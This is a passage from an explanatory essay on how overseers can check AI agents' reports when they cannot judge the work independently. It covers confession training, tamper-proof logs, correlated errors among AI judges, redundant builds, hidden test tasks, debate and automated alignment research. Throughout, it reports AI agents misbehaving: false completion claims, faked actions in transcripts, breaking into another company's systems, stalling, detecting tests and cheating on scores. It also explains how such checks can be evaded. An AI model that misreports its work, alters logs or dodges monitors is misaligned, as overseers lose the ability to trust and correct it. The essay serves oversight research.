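Developers could also train agents to make fewer false reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model gives its usual answer and then a second output, the confession, about how it behaved. Graders score the answer on everything that matters to the user, but they score the confession only for honesty. The model's reward increases if it admits that it cheated on a test or ignored an instruction.

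Confessing doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so a model gains by admitting a false claim. Suppose a false claim of completion has already earned 1 and an honest confession adds 0.5. A model that confesses gets 1.5 instead of 1. If the confession cancelled the original reward, the model would get only 0.5 and would do better to keep quiet. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds. Similarly, Green and Taylor's manager gets an honest "no" only by making it worth as much to the team as a lie.

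OpenAI's researchers argue that confessions should also be harder to fake than answers, because a grader can verify one admitted fault more easily than it can find every fault in an answer. OpenAI reports that the method made misbehaviour much more visible in tests designed to provoke it. But the method alone doesn't remove the reward for a misleading answer, so the overseer has to read the confession as well as the report.

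Confessions also work less well when the agent is honestly mistaken. OpenAI's researchers found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction when they had done so out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong copy of the project may not have known it had anything to confess. Only a comparison with the pull request would have revealed the error.

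Results from an earlier kind of honesty training are discouraging. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet on OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of incomplete reviews. Either OpenAI didn't train them the same way, or honesty learned on impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that are merely long and tedious. The models weren't asked for confessions on OverclaimBench, so its results don't show whether confessions would have revealed the gaps.

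Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the work. A trainer could take one finished task and write three reports on it: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it denies real progress. All three should get the same mark for the work, but only the accurate one should get a high mark for reporting. The overcautious report is needed because an agent penalised only for false claims can avoid them by claiming almost nothing. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. An AI system that learned to simulate the results of an agent's actions did something similar, raising its scores by inserting assurances of success without becoming more accurate.

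### When the record isn't enough

This kind of check depends on a complete record. Some programs store subagents' actions in separate files, and an overseer who didn't collect those files would wrongly conclude that nobody had read the documents the subagents read. Missing records can also make a claim impossible to settle. Yang and colleagues couldn't resolve 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time.

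The agent must also be unable to alter the record. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they expected somebody to inspect their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions. A checker who trusted those transcripts would have confirmed actions that never happened. It is safest for the software around the agent to write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change. Overseers can also compare the log with records kept elsewhere. For example, if an agent says it sent a file to a server, the server should have its own entry.

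An accurate report can still describe poor work. Even the OverclaimBench agents that touched every file missed about a third of the planted defects. Some had only skimmed the files, but agents also failed to report 17 per cent of the defects for which they had seen all the necessary evidence. An overseer can confirm from a log that an agent opened a mathematical proof, read every line and wrote that it found no errors. To find out whether the proof is correct, she needs someone who can follow it or a test that would expose a mistake, and for some work she has neither.

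## When the overseer has no independent way to judge the work

Suppose the hospital dismisses its software team and gives the work to an AI agent that programs better than anyone the manager could hire. After ten weeks, the agent says it has finished the system and couldn't have done so sooner. The manager can use the receptionist's test to check whether the system is finished, but she has no comparable test for whether the agent could have finished it sooner.

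An agent's claim that its work could not have been finished sooner is harder to verify than its claim that the work is finished, because it covers every other way of doing the work. A single quicker way would disprove it, but proving it requires ruling out all of them. That is sometimes possible for simple tasks. A knockout tournament with 16 players needs at least 15 matches, because each match eliminates one player and 15 must be eliminated, but nobody has a similar rule for appointment systems.

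Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of work that is easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes many attempts to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a visitor can quickly see whether it works. However, the visitor can't tell whether the engineers could have built it in half the time.

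Records of similar projects help less here than they did with the human team. If other hospitals' teams took 20 weeks, the agent's ten look impressive even if it could have done the work in two. Speer had the same difficulty with Heisenberg, and Lincoln with McClellan, though Lincoln could question other generals.

### What is left of the four conditions

An informed subordinate needs competence, independence, access to the overseer and protection. If the agent is more capable than its overseers, no person is competent to judge all of its work, but people can still judge parts of it. For example, someone who couldn't write the program can see how much computing power the agent used, or that it stopped for three days.

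Another AI system might be competent to judge the rest. The manager can question it directly at any hour, which is easier access than the Navy's analysts had. It has no job to lose, so it needs a different kind of protection. If its developer's graders preferred reassuring answers, training may have taught it to give them.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The most competent checker available may be another copy of the agent, or a rival company's model trained on much of the same text with similar methods. Such checkers can easily agree and all be wrong.

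### Three witnesses who may share one error

Say the manager thinks the agent is equally likely to be stalling or working as fast as it can. She asks three other AI systems, each of which reports stalling 80 per cent of the time when the agent is stalling and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. All three report stalling.

Each of the three reports is four times as likely if the agent is stalling as if it is not. If the overseer starts from even odds and the systems make their errors independently, the odds of stalling become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a 98 per cent chance. If the systems are copies that always err together, the second and third reports add nothing, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

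Real witnesses will usually fall somewhere between. The table assumes that the three systems sometimes give one shared answer and otherwise judge separately.

| How often they give one shared answer | Odds of stalling after three reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One time in ten | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even an occasional shared answer removes most of the benefit of asking three systems. The loss matters more when all three report that the agent isn't stalling. The chance that it is stalling anyway is then about 1.5 per cent if the systems are independent and 20 per cent if they are copies of one another, so the overseer might reasonably stop worrying only if they are independent.

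### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so researchers have to separate that agreement from shared error. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. If their results actually match on 91 per cent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5.

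*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each answer. The paper found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

The researchers also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so choosing a judge other than the agent doesn't remove the bias.

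*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate pairs agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong.

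Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

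Asking several models for a readiness date may add little, because their forecasting errors tend to be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The average of n equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters, and ten models with a correlation of 0.77 to only 1.26. Adding more models could never raise that above 1.3.

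For an overseer, the most practical measure is how often two reviewers miss the same thing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 of 100 planted faults, and 6 of those are the same. Between them they miss 14 different faults, so the share is 6/14, or 43 per cent. Using both leaves 6 faults undetected, whereas two reviewers whose misses were independent would leave about one. An overseer can run this test herself before deciding whether a second reviewer is worth paying for.

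### Giving the same task to someone else

The manager can avoid relying on opinions by having a second system build the same software. If it finishes in four weeks, the agent's claim that ten weeks was the minimum is false, whatever the second system's motives or biases. She only has to test the finished product, rather than consider every possible way of building it. To avoid paying for everything twice, she can have the second system do a randomly chosen tenth of the work and compare the times on that.

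If the second system also takes ten weeks, she learns less, because both may have overlooked the same shortcut. AI agents working in parallel can settle on much the same approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents looked for ways to correct faults in other models. Of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, 98 per cent used the same basic technique. For power seeking, the figure was 95 per cent.

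The researchers then ran two more agents that could use only methods an AI judge considered novel enough. In a later behavioural test, the new method for power seeking did much better than the first agents' method, while the new method for sycophancy did worse. So the first agents' agreement on power seeking was no evidence that they had found the best method. An overseer who wants to learn from a second attempt should require it to start from a different approach.

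Competing systems could also both work slowly on purpose if each expects that finishing fast will shorten its next deadline, as in the ratchet effect. This is less likely if different developers built them and only the faster one gets more work.

### Mixing in tasks of known difficulty

The overseer can also slip in tasks that she knows how to do quickly. Suppose she mixes 20 of them into the agent's ordinary work, and the agent is needlessly slow on one task in ten. She then has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of catching it at least once. If the agent does all 20 quickly, she can be 95 per cent confident that it is needlessly slow on fewer than about 14 per cent of such tasks.

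Suitable tasks are hard to find when the agent knows more than the overseer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests two sources. One is work that an expert can judge easily but the overseer can't. The expert supplies the answer, and the overseer can find out how well she judges without it. The other is research that people finished after the agent's training data ends, so the agent can't have read the result.

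People can already do both kinds of task, and an agent that does them promptly may behave differently on work nobody has done. The known time is also only the time somebody once took. If a human team took six weeks on a task and the agent takes three, the agent may still have been slow.

The test also fails if the agent can tell which tasks are tests. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic reports that the company found training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. After Anthropic removed the data, the model noticed less often and behaved better. Leike thinks such awareness has had only a small effect on measured improvements so far. An overseer can reduce the risk by taking test tasks from real work instead of writing special ones.

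### Extrapolating from weaker systems

An overseer who could judge earlier versions of the agent can check whether the new one fits the trend. Suppose three successive versions took 40, 20 and 10 days on tasks of the same kind. She would expect the next to take about five. If it says the work can't take less than 12 days, the task may be harder than it looks, the trend may have ended, or the agent may not be working as fast as it could. She can't tell which from the trend alone, but she has reason to ask.

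The trend is only as reliable as her judgment of the earlier versions. If they also worked more slowly than they needed to, she has measured how fast they chose to work. The trend may also stop holding once she can no longer check the results. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to spot because they state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. The same methods may fail on a stronger model.

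Overseers can find out how much their earlier checks missed by repeating them with better tools. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a mathematical model of whether oversight keeps up with AI systems that help to build their successors. The model predicts that a newer audit will find more misbehaviour in the same old system, and EleutherAI found support for this in the documents Anthropic publishes with its AI models. EleutherAI recommends keeping old systems and audits so that researchers can compare them later. If this year's audit finds twice as many faults in last year's system as last year's audit did, this year's audit probably misses some faults in this year's system too. But the overseer may already have acted on the first result by the time a later audit corrects it.

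### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Debate between two AI systems is well suited to testing a claim that work could not have been finished sooner. The first system says that ten weeks was the minimum. The second proposes a quicker plan, the first identifies the step at which that plan would fail, and the second answers the objection. Eventually they disagree about something the manager can check, such as whether a certain program can read a certain file. She doesn't have to consider every plan herself, because the second system has an incentive to find the best one.

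Irving and colleagues proved that debate works under ideal conditions. A judge with one adviser, truthful or not, can settle the problems computer scientists call NP, such as large Sudoku puzzles, because she can check a solution the adviser shows her. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle a class of problems called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes questions about who wins certain games if both sides play perfectly. A claim that one player can force a win covers every reply the other might make, but if the debaters play the game out, the judge has to check only one sequence of moves.

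Real debaters aren't perfect, so researchers have also tested debate in experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI debaters that had read it argued for different answers. Debate raised people's accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent and AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Lying would be easier in a debate about research, where there is often no agreed text to quote. The debaters also weren't more intelligent than the judges, though they knew more about the story.

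Debate can fail when an argument is too long to check. Suppose the first system defends its estimate of ten weeks with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system knows which. The second can truthfully say there must be a mistake somewhere, but if it picks a random step for the judge to examine, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flawed one. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after seeing it in debates between people. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need one. She also can't trust a long argument just because every step looks sound. If each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37 per cent.

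*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a later method to fix this problem. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The paper proves that an honest system can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Real research arguments may not be that stable.

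Bowkis and colleagues also point out that the smaller question a debate leads to may still require judgment. For example, the judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts disagree about such things. Debate still helps if the smaller question is easier than the original, but nobody has established how often that is true in research.

### Is alignment research easier to check than to do?

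AI companies hope to delegate much of alignment research to AI systems, so the overseers couldn't solve the problem themselves. Leike, then at OpenAI, gave a well-known argument for this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that if research is easier to check than to produce, people can let AI systems produce it and spend their time checking it.

His evidence includes reviews of papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet when an experiment sent papers to two committees, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. Even if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since people can share errors, as models do.

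Leike conceded that checking may be much harder when the author wants to hide a flaw. It may also be harder when the checker can't try out the work. If a program might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could take less effort than finding a hidden fault.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth doubts that people can delegate thinking they couldn't do themselves. He begins with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. In such cases, the client's ignorance limits the result however good the expert is. A less scrupulous expert could draw something that satisfied the client and hide its flaws.

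People successfully delegate work they don't understand, as patients do when they hire surgeons, but a patient can usually tell afterwards whether his knee works. Delegation is harder when the buyer wouldn't notice if what she needs were missing. For example, a security hole in a program is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but confirming that there are none is much harder. An agent's claim that it can be ready "no sooner" than a given date is similarly hard to confirm, as is the claim that an AI system is safe, which covers every situation the system might meet.

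*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises the pessimists' worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people train an AI system on research they can't judge, it may learn to repeat their mistakes. Grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps only slightly. The essay gives the example of a 2021 dispute about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Many people who followed the arguments on both sides couldn't tell who was right.

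In the talk *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) and the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which runs experiments, from conceptual research, such as arguments about how future systems will behave. Experiments are easier to evaluate, so people can automate them first and use the results to get better at judging conceptual work. Alignment researchers can also borrow methods from other fields whose work is hard to evaluate, but he finds this only a limited comfort.

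A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI systems might automate research into making AI more capable before they automate alignment research, however hard people work on the latter. Developers can measure capability by results such as revenue and can usually try again after a failure, but they have to rely on human judgment for alignment, where a failure may be permanent.

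By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about current models but said that researchers at Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard tasks without clear standards of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. He argued that this needn't stop them, because an AI researcher of roughly human ability would work in a field its overseers know well, and they could still read and understand what it did. If it then built a better system that they couldn't follow, they would be relying on its judgment.

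A reader replied that people can't isolate judgment from the rest of research and check it. An agent that writes an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about what to measure, what to plot and which results deserve attention. If every copy of the agent makes these decisions the same way, there is no colleague with different habits to notice a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training could make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They catch 50 of the 100. If training then removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and reviewers will catch only 9. The work has half as many errors, but reviewers now catch 18 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent.

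Even correct research can mislead people who combine it carelessly. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a new model is safe or secretly pursuing its own aims. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe are 2^10 to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a one in ten chance of being wrong, there is a one in ten chance that the results are no evidence either way. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times what it would be if the papers were independent, and more papers based on the same theory wouldn't reduce it much.

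### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues showed what AI agents can do as researchers when people can measure the results. Their project, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, appeared in August 2026 and covered ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results.

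The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another scored 20 per cent, and a method that made no improvement on one of the tests scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

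The highest-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison wasn't equal, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and a best score tends to include some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high.

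In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65 per cent on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. So a somewhat weaker system could improve a stronger one, at least on faults it could measure.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Like the agents, the system that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same problems they would miss. None of the cheating attempts produced a method that the researchers reported.

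The agents worked on faults for which people had already built tests. They weren't asked to discover an unknown kind of fault or decide whether the tests measured the right thing, the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Agents could make far fewer attempts at fixing a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for days, so Chen and colleagues expect work on such faults to go more slowly than work on capability.

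An AI system might also deliberately perform below its ability, and an overseer with no independent knowledge of the work might mistake this for real difficulty.

### When the agent doesn't know its own readiness date

An honest AI agent may not know when it will finish, like the hospital's team before it opened the old records. If the agent is working on a problem nobody has solved, it has no similar cases to learn from, and any date it gives is a guess.

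Asking for smaller forecasts works better because the overseer can check them within days or weeks. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs an expensive experiment. Such a model could also learn when to stop an experiment early and which quick tests predict the results of slow ones.

That still may not give the overseer a date. Suppose each experiment takes two days, and the agent thinks it equally likely that one in 20 or one in 200 will solve the problem. The average wait is 40 days at the first rate and 400 at the second. Even if the agent correctly predicts that each of the next ten experiments will probably fail, neither it nor the overseer will learn much about which rate is right. An honest report would include both figures and describe a result that would help distinguish the two rates. A report of only "about 40 days" leaves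 out the uncertainty the overseer most needs to know about.
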